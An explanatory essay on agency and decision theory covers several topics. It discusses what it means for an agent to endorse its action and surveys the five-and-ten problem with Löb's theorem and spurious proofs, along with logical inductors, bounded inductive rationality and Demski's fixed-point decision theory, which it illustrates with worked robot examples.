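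On the simplest account, an agent endorses what it does if it ranks the outcome above the alternatives. This seems correct for two of the robots. The comparing robot ranks 10 above 4 and gets 10, so it endorses going left. If the record robot is stuck going right, it doesn't endorse going right, because it ranks the other outcome higher. But the account also counts the prophecy robot as endorsing going left if the stranger's coin sends it there, since it gets the outcome it ranks highest. That robot would have gone right just as readily if the coin had landed the other way, so at most it should be pleased about where it ended up. We can repair the account by also requiring that the agent's ranking help produce the belief it acts on. Then only the comparing robot counts as endorsing its action.

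We also have to know what counts as a ranking. In "Free Agency", an essay in his collection *Free Will*, Watson (1982) contrasts two views of practical reasoning. On Hume's view, we use reason to work out how to satisfy our desires, but not to decide which outcomes we should want. On Plato's view, we use reason to judge what is worth having, and these judgements also motivate us. Watson favours a Platonic distinction between wanting something and valuing it. If we inferred an addict's ranking from his behaviour, we might put the drug first, even though he may think taking it is worthless or worse. Watson considers the addict's action unfree because the addict's own desires prevent him from getting what he values most.

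The number 10 on the robot's left-hand door could mean that the robot is strongly drawn to that door, or that it judges what is behind the door to be good. The robot is too simple for anything in it to settle which reading is right. Only the second reading looks like endorsement, so even the robot that compares its options endorses one only if we generously treat its numbers as judgments of value.

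### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971, reprinted in Watson) explains endorsement in terms of desires about desires. Frankfurt imagines two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, but he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The other addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him. Frankfurt calls anyone who doesn't care in this way a "wanton", and he thinks all animals and very young children are wantons.

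Frankfurt adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew it if it began to fade. He couldn't have done otherwise, but he takes the drug of his own free will because he wants his desire for the drug to move him to act.

Frankfurt emphasizes "second-order volitions", which are wants that a particular desire be the one that leads to action. Wanting to have the desire isn't enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but he doesn't want to take the drug and might make sure that he couldn't.

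By this standard, all three robots are wantons. We gave them preferences about the prizes but none about which preferences should move them to act. The comparing robot's skill at choosing makes no difference, since Frankfurt allows that a wanton can reason very well about how to get what it wants.

We could give the robots preferences of this further kind. If the robot that trusts strangers wants the prizes rather than the strangers to determine its credence, it is like the unwilling addict, even on days when a stranger happens to send it to the better door. This is a better result than that of the simple ranking account, on which the robot endorses what it does on those days. If the robot instead wants to do whatever strangers tell it, it endorses going right and collecting 4, although it would rather have 10. Similarly, a monk who has vowed obedience can endorse doing the task the abbot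 gives him even if he would prefer another.

Watson objects that a second-order desire is just another desire. If I can be a wanton about my desire for the drug, I can also be a wanton about my desire not to be moved by it. I would seem to need a third-order desire to give the second-order one special authority, and so on without end. Watson thinks Frankfurt has the explanation backwards, because a higher-order desire has this authority only if the person already identifies with it.

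Frankfurt considered the threat of a regress in the original essay and replied that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has decided that there are no further questions to ask. This explains how the series can end without our having to form infinitely many desires, but not why its end should have any authority. We could give the robot a component that registers approval of its credence, and another, impossible to switch off, that registers approval of the first component. The robot's approval would then be as decisive as we liked, but it is hard to believe that this was what the robot had lacked.

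The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes how others have looked for an attitude that doesn't need approval from another one. Velleman proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. He thought that an agent can't disown this desire. Anyone who rejected it for a reason would be acting on it. Bratman proposed long-term policies about which desires to treat as reasons, because such policies help make someone the same agent over time. Alfred Mele doubts that we need any such attitude. An addict who hates his craving still takes the drug himself, so he participates in the action, though in a defective way.

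Mele's point suggests that we shouldn't use endorsement to decide whether the robot acts at all, since that may be a separate question from whether it endorses what it does. However, Velleman's proposal does seem to identify a rudimentary form of endorsement that the comparing robot has and the others lack, because its belief about what it will do responds to the reasons for doing it.

### Approving of how the belief arose

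Frankfurt places no restriction on where second-order volitions come from. Watson asks about the citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose upbringing trains them to be content. They may want to be moved by the desires that move them, yet something seems wrong. Watson admits that his own account faces the same problem, since conditioning could produce values as easily as desires.

One might therefore say that an agent endorses an action only if it approves of the process that led it to believe it would take that action. The example of the neuroscientists' chip shows the appeal of this idea. After your walk, you may agree that the fresh air was a good reason to go, and even be glad that you went for that reason. But if you learned that the scientists had made the fresh air seem so attractive, you might not want to call the decision your own.

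If the three robots care about the prizes and can examine how they work, only the comparing robot would have reason to approve of what it found, as one would hope. It would find that its credence came from comparing the prizes, which is a good way to get the better one. The record robot would find that it goes right because it has mostly gone right before, and the prophecy robot would find that it goes wherever a coin sends it. These two would have no reason to approve even in runs that took them to the better door.

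But if approval is another state of the agent, it also needs a source. The stranger could tell the prophecy robot that trusting strangers is a good policy, and the robot would believe him. Its approval would then come from the process it approves of. Asking whether the robot also approves of how it came to approve would restart Watson's regress.

To distinguish believing in a business from deceiving people about it, Salamon asks whether what its chief executive says would still have the intended effect if everybody could see how he came to say it. An investor would not invest if he saw that a forecast of huge profits was invented to get his money, but he might still want to join if he saw that the plan came from an honest search for something worth building. We can similarly ask whether an agent's belief about its own action would survive if the agent saw how the belief arose and could revise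 it in the light of what it wants. This test doesn't require the agent to have any actual attitude towards the process, so it avoids the regress.

The comparing robot's credence would survive the test. A prophecy robot that could revise its credence would drop the announcement "right" once it saw that the coin had produced it and that "left" would also have come true. It would keep the announcement "left", but only after comparing the prizes, which would make it a comparing robot. The test doesn't fully solve the problem of *Brave New World*, though, because citizens who were conditioned thoroughly enough might learn all about it and carry on as before.

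An agent can also pass the test and still dislike the result. For example, someone might approve of settling a dispute by tossing a coin, lose the toss, and do what she agreed to do while still thinking it the worse option.

### Outcomes, actions and beliefs

Part of the difficulty is that an agent could endorse the outcome, the action that leads to it, or the belief that leads to the action. These endorsements usually go together, so it is easy to miss that an agent can endorse any one of the three without the others.

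A player may hope that her opponent, who needs the prize money, wins the match. She endorses the outcome in which she loses, but she doesn't endorse throwing the match if she thinks that's cheating. Conversely, a witness may endorse telling the truth in court although she dreads what it will do to her friend. The simple ranking account deals with outcomes, so it will misdescribe both people unless we count cheating and lying as parts of the outcomes they rank.

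Endorsing a belief is different again. It can mean regarding the belief as accurate or well supported, or regarding it as worth having. A gloomy player may endorse her belief that she will lose in the first sense, since her record supports it, while wanting very much to win. The record robot's belief that it will go right is also well supported, whether or not going right is a good idea. Overconfidence in the robot with the worn wheel can be endorsed in the second sense, because it is worth having even though it is inaccurate. A designer who cared only about accuracy would reject that overconfident belief but still agree that the robot should try to go left.

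With the original prizes, the comparing robot ends up with a belief worth having, an action worth taking and the outcome it likes best. But suppose someone offers it 7 to hold a credence of 0 that it will go left. That credence is worth 7 + 4 = 11, because the robot will also go right and collect the 4. A credence of 1 is still worth 10, so the robot takes the 7 and goes right.

The payment is what Antill calls a pragmatic reason, since it shows only that having the belief would be good. The robot still prefers what is behind the left-hand door, and it would go left if it could still keep the 7. It goes through the right-hand door only because it can't have the belief without the action.

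## Proofs about one's own action that make themselves true

The comparing robot found the better door by working out what each credence would lead to. This was easy because we told it what was behind the doors and how its circuit worked. Suppose an agent instead has to prove such facts itself and never makes a mistake. A proof can still lead it to take the worse option, and the proof can be correct only because the agent takes that option.

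### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. The agent is a program that knows its own source code. Its world is another program, which pays out whatever the agent takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the problem, the agent searches for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

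If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y.

An agent can take a 5 or a 10, and it searches for a proof that taking the 5 pays x and taking the 10 pays y. If it finds such a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. If it finds none in the time it has, it takes the 10. An agent that searches for long enough always takes the 5, even though the 10 pays more.

The sentence responsible is this one, which we can call S:

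If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0.

The "if" in S is the one logicians use in proofs. "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the whole sentence is true whatever B is, and logicians call it vacuously true. For example, if nobody ever opens a certain letter, the sentence "If somebody opens the letter, it will explode" is vacuously true.

The argument also needs a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if it can prove a sentence P, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. If □ stands for "it is provable that", the theorem is:

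□(□P → P) → □P

A trustworthy system can prove "if the system can prove P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one might expect it to prove the statement for every P.

For most sentences, the existence of a proof has no effect on the facts. S is different because the agent acts on what it proves:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent, given enough time, will find a proof of it.
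2. According to S, the 5 pays more than the 10, so the agent takes the 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of S is vacuously true.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

Therefore, the agent finds a proof of S and takes the 5.

The first five steps show only that S would come true if the agent proved it. Similarly, the stranger's announcement of "right" would come true if the robot believed it. But so would "left", so a coin had to decide between them. Here Löb's theorem, instead of a coin, settles that S is true.

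Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but real programs have limited time. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited resources and used it to show that such agents can benefit from proofs about each other. Suppose two copies of a program play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If each cooperates when it can prove that the other will, a proof that they both cooperate would make them both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The theorem doesn't depend on what the agents want, which is why it can lead to a good outcome for these programs even though it led to a bad one for the agent with the two bills.

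### True beliefs and a useless comparison

The agent that takes the 5 has no false beliefs. It correctly believes that it will take the 5 and get 5. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10. "If I take the 10, I get 10" and "if I take the 10, I get a million" are true for the same reason. The agent's mistake is to use one of these sentences to answer the different question of what it would get if it took the 10. The fatalist in the air raid confused two meanings of "whether or not" in much the same way.

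This is a problem for the account on which an agent endorses an action if its ranking of the outcomes helps produce the belief it acts on. The agent prefers more money to less, and it takes the 5 because 5 is more than 0, so it seems to endorse taking the 5. We can exclude this case by adding that the figures an agent compares must not depend on which option it takes. The 0 in S fails this condition because S, which was supposed to justify taking the 5, is true only because the agent took the 5. If the agent had taken the 10, S would have been false.

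Thinking for longer doesn't help, because if the agent had given up its search early, it would have found no proof and taken the 10. Experience doesn't help either, because an agent that always takes the 5 never sees the result of taking the 10.

People can have equally strange beliefs about options they reject. In a longer web version of *Embedded Agency*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), someone who knows she will take the ten dollars tries to imagine taking the five and concludes that she would have to be blind. This belief does her no harm, since she still takes the ten. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option, so it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they don't know how people avoid this mistake.

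Demski and Garrabrant concede that it was "slightly" cheating to design the agent so that it takes the 10 by default and the 5 in response to a proof. An agent that instead looks for short proofs first, and takes whichever bill comes out ahead in the first complete comparison, takes the 10, because the correct payoffs are very easy to prove. But if we rewrite the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the correct proofs become longer while the misleading ones hardly do, so this agent may find a misleading proof first and take the 5.

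In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains that the derivation also requires the agent to know that its proof search will find a misleading proof, if there is one, before the correct one. If the agent could always assume this, it could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the 10, and it would contradict itself.

Somebody else can also choose which proof comes first. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem, describes an agent that checks a proof it receives from outside and, if the proof validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. A malicious supplier can give it a valid proof that leads it to a bad choice. Unlike the prophecy robot, which was easy to mislead because it believed whatever it heard, this agent can be misled even though it checks everything it accepts.

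### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov proposed that the agent first search for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. Otherwise, it compares payoffs. Slepnev called this playing "chicken with the universe" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses between the possible outputs of the agent's program, taking account of every place where somebody runs or predicts it.

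Suppose an agent with this rule could prove "if I take the 10, I get 0". By reading the world's program, it can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10". It can't get both amounts, so it could prove that it won't take the 10. The rule would then make it take the 10, and it would have proved something false. This can't happen if its system proves only truths, so the agent never finds the misleading proof. It compares 5 with 10 and takes the 10. The agent is disposed to defy proofs that it won't take the 10, as Bob the rebel defied forecasts, but it never finds such a proof.

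The rule's obvious drawback is that it protects the agent by keeping it ignorant of what it will do. Benson-Tilsen doubts that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule, but he also proves that, for a simple class of agents, nothing else guarantees the best result. These agents consider the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and accept the first one they can prove. The only safe order starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. This order has the same effect as the rule, because an agent that could prove it wouldn't take an action would accept the highest payoff for that action and so have a reason to take it.

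Slepnev's agent also relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given sentence is provable. Real programs find some proofs and miss others. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant points out that such a program might fail to prove "I take the 5" but prove "I take the 5, and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule wouldn't apply to the second sentence, and the program could use that sentence to complete the misleading argument.

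Soares and Fallenstein show that the trick works only for an agent that is evaluating its own options. They consider a program that always answers "Low", although "Med" would pay more and "High" would pay the most. The program provably never answers "Med", so the statement "if it answers 'Med', it gets the highest payoff" is vacuously true. A procedure that looks for such proofs may therefore recommend "Med" over "High". They also ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, and they doubt that logical implication is the right way to express what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

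Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that a conditional does express this if it is much easier to prove than the claim that its first half is false. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a choice between two actions. The first pays 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the second pays 5. The agent takes the first action only if it can prove in arithmetic that doing so pays 10. Nearly everyone is confident that arithmetic is consistent, so the first action looks better. But the agent can reason as follows:

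1. Suppose I take the first action. Then I have proved that it pays 10.
2. Anyone can check that I take it by running my program, so arithmetic also proves that I get 10.
3. I get 10 only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic proves its own consistency.
4. As Kurt Gödel showed, arithmetic can do this only if it is inconsistent.

Therefore, if I take the first action, I get 0.

The agent settles for 5. The rule against self-proofs doesn't help, because arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't take the first action. Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a similar case, in which a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent, and the agent proves that crossing would be a disaster. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski notes that an agent with slightly looser reasoning might miss this proof and cross. He finds this unsatisfying, because improving the agent's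 reasoning would then make its choices worse.

### Trying each action occasionally

The agent can get into trouble even if it doesn't reason with certainty. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same argument can apply within that 95%. Garrabrant also objects that if the agent never takes the 10, it has no good reason to think that it might. He distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from exploration, in which the agent actually takes each action with some small probability, usually written ε.

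Suppose the agent faces the same two bills a thousand times and takes the 10 at random in 1% of cases. It will take the 10 about ten times and receive 10 each time, which is enough to show that the 10 is better. From then on it will choose the 10 and take the 5 only when it explores, which costs an average of 5 cents per choice. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the rest.

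Exploration does more harm when mistakes are permanent. An agent that explores by shutting itself down 1% of the time will last about a hundred choices on average. Exploration can also mislead an agent, because doing something at random can have different results from doing it as a matter of course. The MIRI version gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a single anomaly. Exploration would therefore teach the agent that stealing is profitable, even though an agent disposed to steal whenever it's profitable wouldn't get the job.

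### Logical inductors

Both drawbacks remain when the agent has credences about mathematics instead of proofs. A logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns credences to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. We can picture each credence as the price of a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, in a market whose traders are programs with limited computing time. The inductor has to set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists consequences of this condition, including that the inductor makes well-calibrated predictions about other programs and can introspect on its own beliefs.

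An agent could use a logical inductor to estimate how much it would get if it takes each bill, then take the bill with the higher estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why this can fail. The first obstacle is that nobody observes the results of actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose one trader in the inductor's market starts with most of the money and bets that the 10 will pay less than the 5. Its bets about the 10 are conditional on the agent taking it, so they are cancelled if the agent takes the 5. The agent takes the 5 because the bets have lowered the price for the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The market's rule against exploitable prices doesn't prevent this, because no trader can profit from correcting a price that is never tested.

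If the agent explored, the trader would lose money whenever the agent took the 10, and the agent would learn to prefer the 10. But Garrabrant gives an example in which exploration misleads the agent. Suppose the agent receives whatever it takes, plus 100 times a predictor's credence that it will take the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would end up with 105, and one that reliably took the 10 would end up with 10. But the predictor has no more information than the agent and can't foresee when the agent will explore. In exploratory rounds the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and the 10 pays 5 more. So the agent learns to take the 10 almost every time and loses the 100. A defender of causal decision theory might approve of taking the 10, since this is a form of Newcomb's problem, but the agent would have been better off if it had committed beforehand to taking the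 5.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns information that the agent has and a powerful predictor lacks. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent learns its value before choosing a bill. If the bit is 1, the agent receives an extra 100 if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. An agent that always takes the 10 gets 10. An agent that takes the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 gets 5 or 110 with equal probability, for an average of 57.5. But once the agent knows the bit is 0, taking the 5 only costs it money, and once it knows the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0, so it takes the 10 in both cases.

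Poker players face a similar problem, because a player who bluffs only when it suits her current hand reveals what she holds. Updateless decision theory handles ordinary uncertainty of this kind by choosing a policy based on the agent's original beliefs. Garrabrant doesn't know how to do the same for a logical inductor, which has no comparable set of original beliefs about mathematics.

One reply in the comments on Garrabrant's post says that an inductor will handle the simple five-and-ten problem if it gives credence 1 to everything already proved, because the payoffs in that problem are easy to prove. Garrabrant's example was meant to illustrate choices whose payoffs the agent can only learn from experience.

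### Testing whatever promises more

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what untaken actions would have paid. Their agent faces a long series of choices. Each time it picks an option and estimates its reward, while various hypotheses recommend options and promise rewards of their own. The theory imposes two conditions:

1. In the long run, the agent's estimates mustn't exceed its rewards on average.
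2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

Suppose such an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and always takes the 5, estimating its reward at 5. One hypothesis recommends taking the 10 and promises a reward of 10, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields the promised 10, so the total shortfall stays at 0. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, after which its own estimate must be at least 10. To avoid overestimating, it must then take the 10 almost every day. A hypothesis that the 10 pays nothing can't prevent this, because the agent only has to test hypotheses that promise more than its own estimate.

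The theory also deals with a choice that makes perfect self-knowledge contradictory. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent knew it would choose, the other would be worth more. So no agent can know its choice and the value of both options and still choose the better one. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns from its rewards to take the first option and expect 1/2.

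This is an improvement for choices that an agent makes repeatedly, but it doesn't settle the original problem. The guarantees hold only in the long run, so an agent that faces the two bills once may still take the 5. Testing also has much the same drawback as exploration, because the agent has to do what a hypothesis recommends to find out whether doing so brings the promised reward. And the theory doesn't explain how someone who has never seen either bill knows that she should take the 10.

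### Whether perfect self-prediction is a decision

*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a 2019 forum post, proposes that prediction and decision coincide in an agent that knows itself well enough. Such an agent predicts its action by modelling its own thoughts, and if the model is complete, running it amounts to deliberating. Conversely, someone who carries out a decision has correctly predicted her own action. The post concludes that akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, is a failure of self-prediction.

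A reader objected that someone can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. The post's author replied that if she knows exactly what she will do, supposing that she acts differently contradicts what she knows. The reader answered that he can know every move a chess program will make and still ask what would happen if it made another. Another commenter compared people to two agents sharing a skull, one that writes blog posts and one that prefers to lie in bed. The second agent can still win even if the person predicts that it will.

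The objection seems right. A woman who is certain that she will stay in bed until noon may think it would be better to get up. She only has to prefer getting up to staying in bed, and doesn't need a theory of how she could have come to get up. Her prediction is perfect, but she is still acting against her better judgement. The author replied that akrasia is part of the world, so failing to find a way around it is a failure of knowledge. But she may know all about her weakness and still have no way around it.

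Running a complete model of one's own thoughts is, in a sense, a way of deciding, because if the thoughts include weighing the options, the model has to weigh them too. But the quality of the decision depends on those thoughts, not on how accurate the prediction is. The agent that proves S predicts its action perfectly, yet it takes the smaller bill. It isn't akratic, since it doesn't know that the 10 would have been better.

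The post also notes that an agent may have many such fixed points and suggests that the agent's real decision is which one to adopt.

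## Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs: fixed-point decision theory

Believing something about your own abilities can help make it true. In an example from *On decision-prediction fixed points*, someone who thinks she is competent works to improve and becomes more competent, while someone who thinks she is incompetent gives up and gets worse. The post recommends adopting the most productive belief but offers no procedure for finding it. Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, is an attempt to supply one. Abram Demski presents it in the essay *FixDT*, which credits the name to Scott Garrabrant and the ideas to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Demski and several others, in roughly that order.

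### Choosing credences that remain accurate

Demski begins with an example from the Harry Potter books, where you can walk through a wall to a hidden railway platform only if you believe you can. A textbook reasoner starts with some credences and updates them on evidence, so unless it happened to start out believing it could walk through the wall, it would never reach the platform. FixDT starts instead with a function, b. Given any credences the agent might adopt, b returns the credences the agent thinks would then be accurate. Demski calls b a "belief", though it is an opinion about what would happen if the agent held various beliefs.

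For the robot at the two doors, p is its credence that it will go left, and b(p) is how likely it thinks it would be to go left if it held that credence. The function b is the robot's estimate of r, the function we used earlier to describe how the world actually responds to its credence, and this estimate can be wrong. If an agent thinks its credence makes no difference, b is constant. For example, if it thinks there is a 30% chance of rain whatever it believes, b always returns 0.3, and 0.3 is the only fixed point.

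FixDT then imposes two requirements:

1. The epistemic constraint: the agent must settle on a fixed point, a p for which b(p) = p.
2. The instrumental constraint: if there are several fixed points, it must settle on the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a placebo cures people who believe it will, even if they know it is a placebo. Believing that it will work and believing that it won't are both fixed points, and FixDT recommends the first because it is better to be cured.

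The robot with reversed wiring had no fixed point, so it could never meet the first requirement. Demski avoids this by requiring b to be continuous, which means that its graph has no jumps. For a single credence, b(p) is at least p when p = 0 and at most p when p = 1, so if b never jumps, b(p) must equal p somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of credences.

Continuity does not make the reversed circuit any easier to predict. Demski's own example is the sentence "This sentence has a probability below 1/2," which is true if you give it a probability below 1/2 and false otherwise. An agent with a continuous b can only approximate this jump with a very steep slope, which crosses the line b(p) = p at about 1/2. The agent therefore settles on 1/2, although a circuit that could measure its credence exactly would make the sentence false. Demski suggests treating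 continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. If neither the agent nor the circuit can distinguish 0.4999 from 0.5001, then 1/2 is a reasonable credence.

### Actions as whatever one's credences control

An agent could use FixDT to choose its credences and then use ordinary decision theory to choose its actions. Demski finds it more elegant to decide only once. If we connect a motor to a robot's credence that the motor will run, choosing the credence also chooses the action. The agent then needs no list of possible actions, because an action is just a part of the world that responds to its credences. Demski says typing is no different in kind from a general deploying troops, since "the fingers react to what I expect them to type" and the troops go where the general expects them to go. *Agents as Webs of Beliefs*, an informal model from June 2026, also pursues this sort of unification,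 treating beliefs, goals and actions as three aspects of a single phenomenon.

Observations can fit the same scheme. We could treat a camera as a hypothesis that sets the relevant credences to whatever it detects, and give it enough weight to override everything else.

FixDT can also explain cooperation. If I think your chance of cooperating is tied to mine, I can choose a fixed point at which we both probably cooperate, and if I am right about the tie, you will do the same. This resembles the proofs that allow two programs to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski doesn't consider this explanation a great advance, because nobody has shown that agents would learn to believe in such a tie.

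### When accuracy permits every credence

In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case called Leap that shows why the instrumental constraint is needed. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, trying to find the courage to leap across. His chance of success equals his confidence, so if he is 30% confident, he has a 30% chance. Here b(p) = p, and every credence is a fixed point.

Suppose Bob revises his credence whenever another one looks more accurate, as Skyrms's deliberators revise theirs when another option looks better. He will never revise it, because whatever credence he has is exactly right. *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* discusses the claim that truth leaves the answer to many questions open, and the claim seems correct in this case. Expected squared error, p(1 − p), is lower for extreme credences, since it is 0 at both ends and 1/4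 in the middle, but it doesn't determine whether Bob should be certain that he will cross or certain that he will fall. Under FixDT, he should be certain that he will cross, since he would rather live.

Another of Greaves's cases shows that the epistemic constraint differs from a rule to be as accurate as possible. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled funds. The colleague is very good at predicting how confident she is of his guilt, and the more confident she is, the likelier he is to have scrambled some files that she has read. Suppose the files contain eight statements. If Charlie is certain that he is guilty, he has scrambled them, and she can only give each statement a credence of 1/2. Her squared errors are then 0 for his guilt and 1/4 for each statement, or 2 in total. If she were certain that he was innocent, the files would be intact and she could be certain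 of all eight statements. Her only error would be about his guilt, for a total of 1.

A rule to minimise total error would therefore have Charlie believe something she has conclusive evidence against. This is awkward for the view that accuracy is the fundamental good and that the rules of belief are justified by how well they secure it. Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* calls this view accuracy-first epistemology and mentions Greaves among its recent critics. FixDT doesn't have this problem. The colleague is guilty whatever Charlie believes, so b always returns a credence of 1 in his guilt, and her only fixed point combines this with a credence of 1/2 in each statement. Under FixDT, an agent can use her preferences to choose between fixed points, but she can never accept an error on one question to gain accuracy on others.

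### Two robots with the same accurate belief

The robot's original circuit has a jump at 1/2. Suppose we replace it with a smoother one that sends the robot left with this probability:

b(p) = 3p² − 2p³

Suppose also that the robot knows this. If its credence is 0.9, the circuit sends it left about 97% of the time, and if its credence is 0.1, about 3% of the time. Setting b(p) equal to p gives three fixed points. Going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 4, so each fixed point is worth 4 + 6p:

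| Credence in going left | What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always goes right | 4 |
| 1/2 | goes left half the time | 7 |
| 1 | always goes left | 10 |

A robot that follows FixDT finds all three, compares their values and adopts a credence of 1.

A robot that cares only about accuracy might start with a credence of 0.4 that it will go left. Its circuit would then send it left with probability 0.352, so it lowers its credence to 0.352. But that lowers the probability to about 0.28, so it lowers its credence again. The next values are about 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, and the robot ends up certain that it will go right. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time should usually start saying 80%, but this kind of correction doesn't work for the robot, because the frequency changes whenever the forecast does.

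Both robots end up acting on a perfectly accurate belief, but only the first chose its belief for its value. If the second had started at 0.6, its corrections would have taken it up to 1 and it would also have gone left, making the difference harder to notice. But if we then swapped the prizes, the FixDT robot would go right, while the correcting robot, still starting at 0.6, would go left.

The FixDT robot needs a way to find every fixed point, such as an exhaustive search. In reply to a reader, Demski pointed out that if repeated correction is guaranteed to bring an agent to a fixed point, there will often be only one, which "takes away the whole idea of FixDT". Skyrms's kind of deliberation also makes it harder to compare equilibria.

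### The good fixed point that the robot cannot learn

The comparison was easy because the robot already knew how its circuit worked. Demski wants robots to learn this for themselves, because removing the list of actions achieves little if a programmer still has to specify what the robot controls.

A robot that is unsure how the world reacts to its credences can take a weighted average of several hypotheses, each a function from credences to credences. If the hypotheses are compatible, their constraints combine and the weights don't matter. Suppose one hypothesis sets the probability of rain to 1/5 and constrains nothing else, and another treats rain and a picnic's cancellation as the same event, so it makes them equally likely. Every fixed point of the average then gives both rain and cancellation a probability of 1/5.

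Suppose the robot is considering the correct hypothesis, 3p² − 2p³, and a rival on which its chance of going left is only half its credence, or p/2. If the rival has weight w, the robot's b is:

b(p) = (1 − w)(3p² − 2p³) + w(p/2)

One fixed point is 0. To find any others, we can set b(p) equal to p and divide by p:

(1 − w)(3p − 2p²) + w/2 = 1

The maximum of 3p − 2p² is 9/8, at p = 3/4. The left-hand side is therefore at most 9/8 − 5w/8, which is less than 1 when w > 1/5. So if a rival has more than a fifth of the weight, the only fixed point is 0.

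If the rival hypothesis has a weight of 1/4, the robot has to adopt a credence of 0, and it goes right and collects 4. Both hypotheses gave this outcome probability 1, since both give 0 when p is 0, so the robot learns nothing about which is correct. The same thing happens on every later run, and the robot keeps going through the worse door even though it gives the true hypothesis a weight of 3/4.

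A rival with less weight usually disappears quickly. If its weight is 1/10, the robot's best fixed point is about 0.94, at which it actually goes left about 99% of the time, while the rival implies a chance of about 47%. If the robot revises the weights by Bayes' rule, each left turn roughly halves the rival's weight, and the robot's credence rises towards 1. But the robot has about a 1% chance of going right on the first run. That would raise the rival's weight to more than 80%, and the robot's credence would then stay at 0.

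Demski gives a general version of this problem, in which the rival moves every credence halfway towards the bad fixed point, and offers it as a reason for pessimism rather than an impossibility proof. The problem arises because the robot observes only what happens at the credence it adopts. If it could see how the circuit would react to every credence, it would only have to fit a curve to the results.

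### Blocking an option at no cost

The rival hypothesis resembles the trader in Garrabrant's example, who bet against the ten-dollar bill and never lost money because the agent never took the bill. Researchers call this the "futarchy hack". Futarchy is a proposed form of government in which people bet on the results of different policies, and the government adopts the policy with the best forecast. Bets on the other policies are cancelled. Someone who dislikes a policy can therefore bet heavily that it would turn out badly. If this lowers the forecast enough, the government rejects the policy and the bettor gets the money back.

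Demski thinks the best remedy for this may be the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, in which an agent has to test any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent expects. But Demski has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT. One obstacle is that such a hypothesis might recommend a credence that isn't one of the agent's fixed points, and the agent would then have to break the epistemic constraint to test it.

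In a list of ideas for future work, Demski suggests that we could also view a hypothesis as having preferences, since ruling out a fixed point is in effect a vote against it. On this view, the hypothesis p/2 misinforms the robot about its wheels and also has the same effect as a wish to go right.

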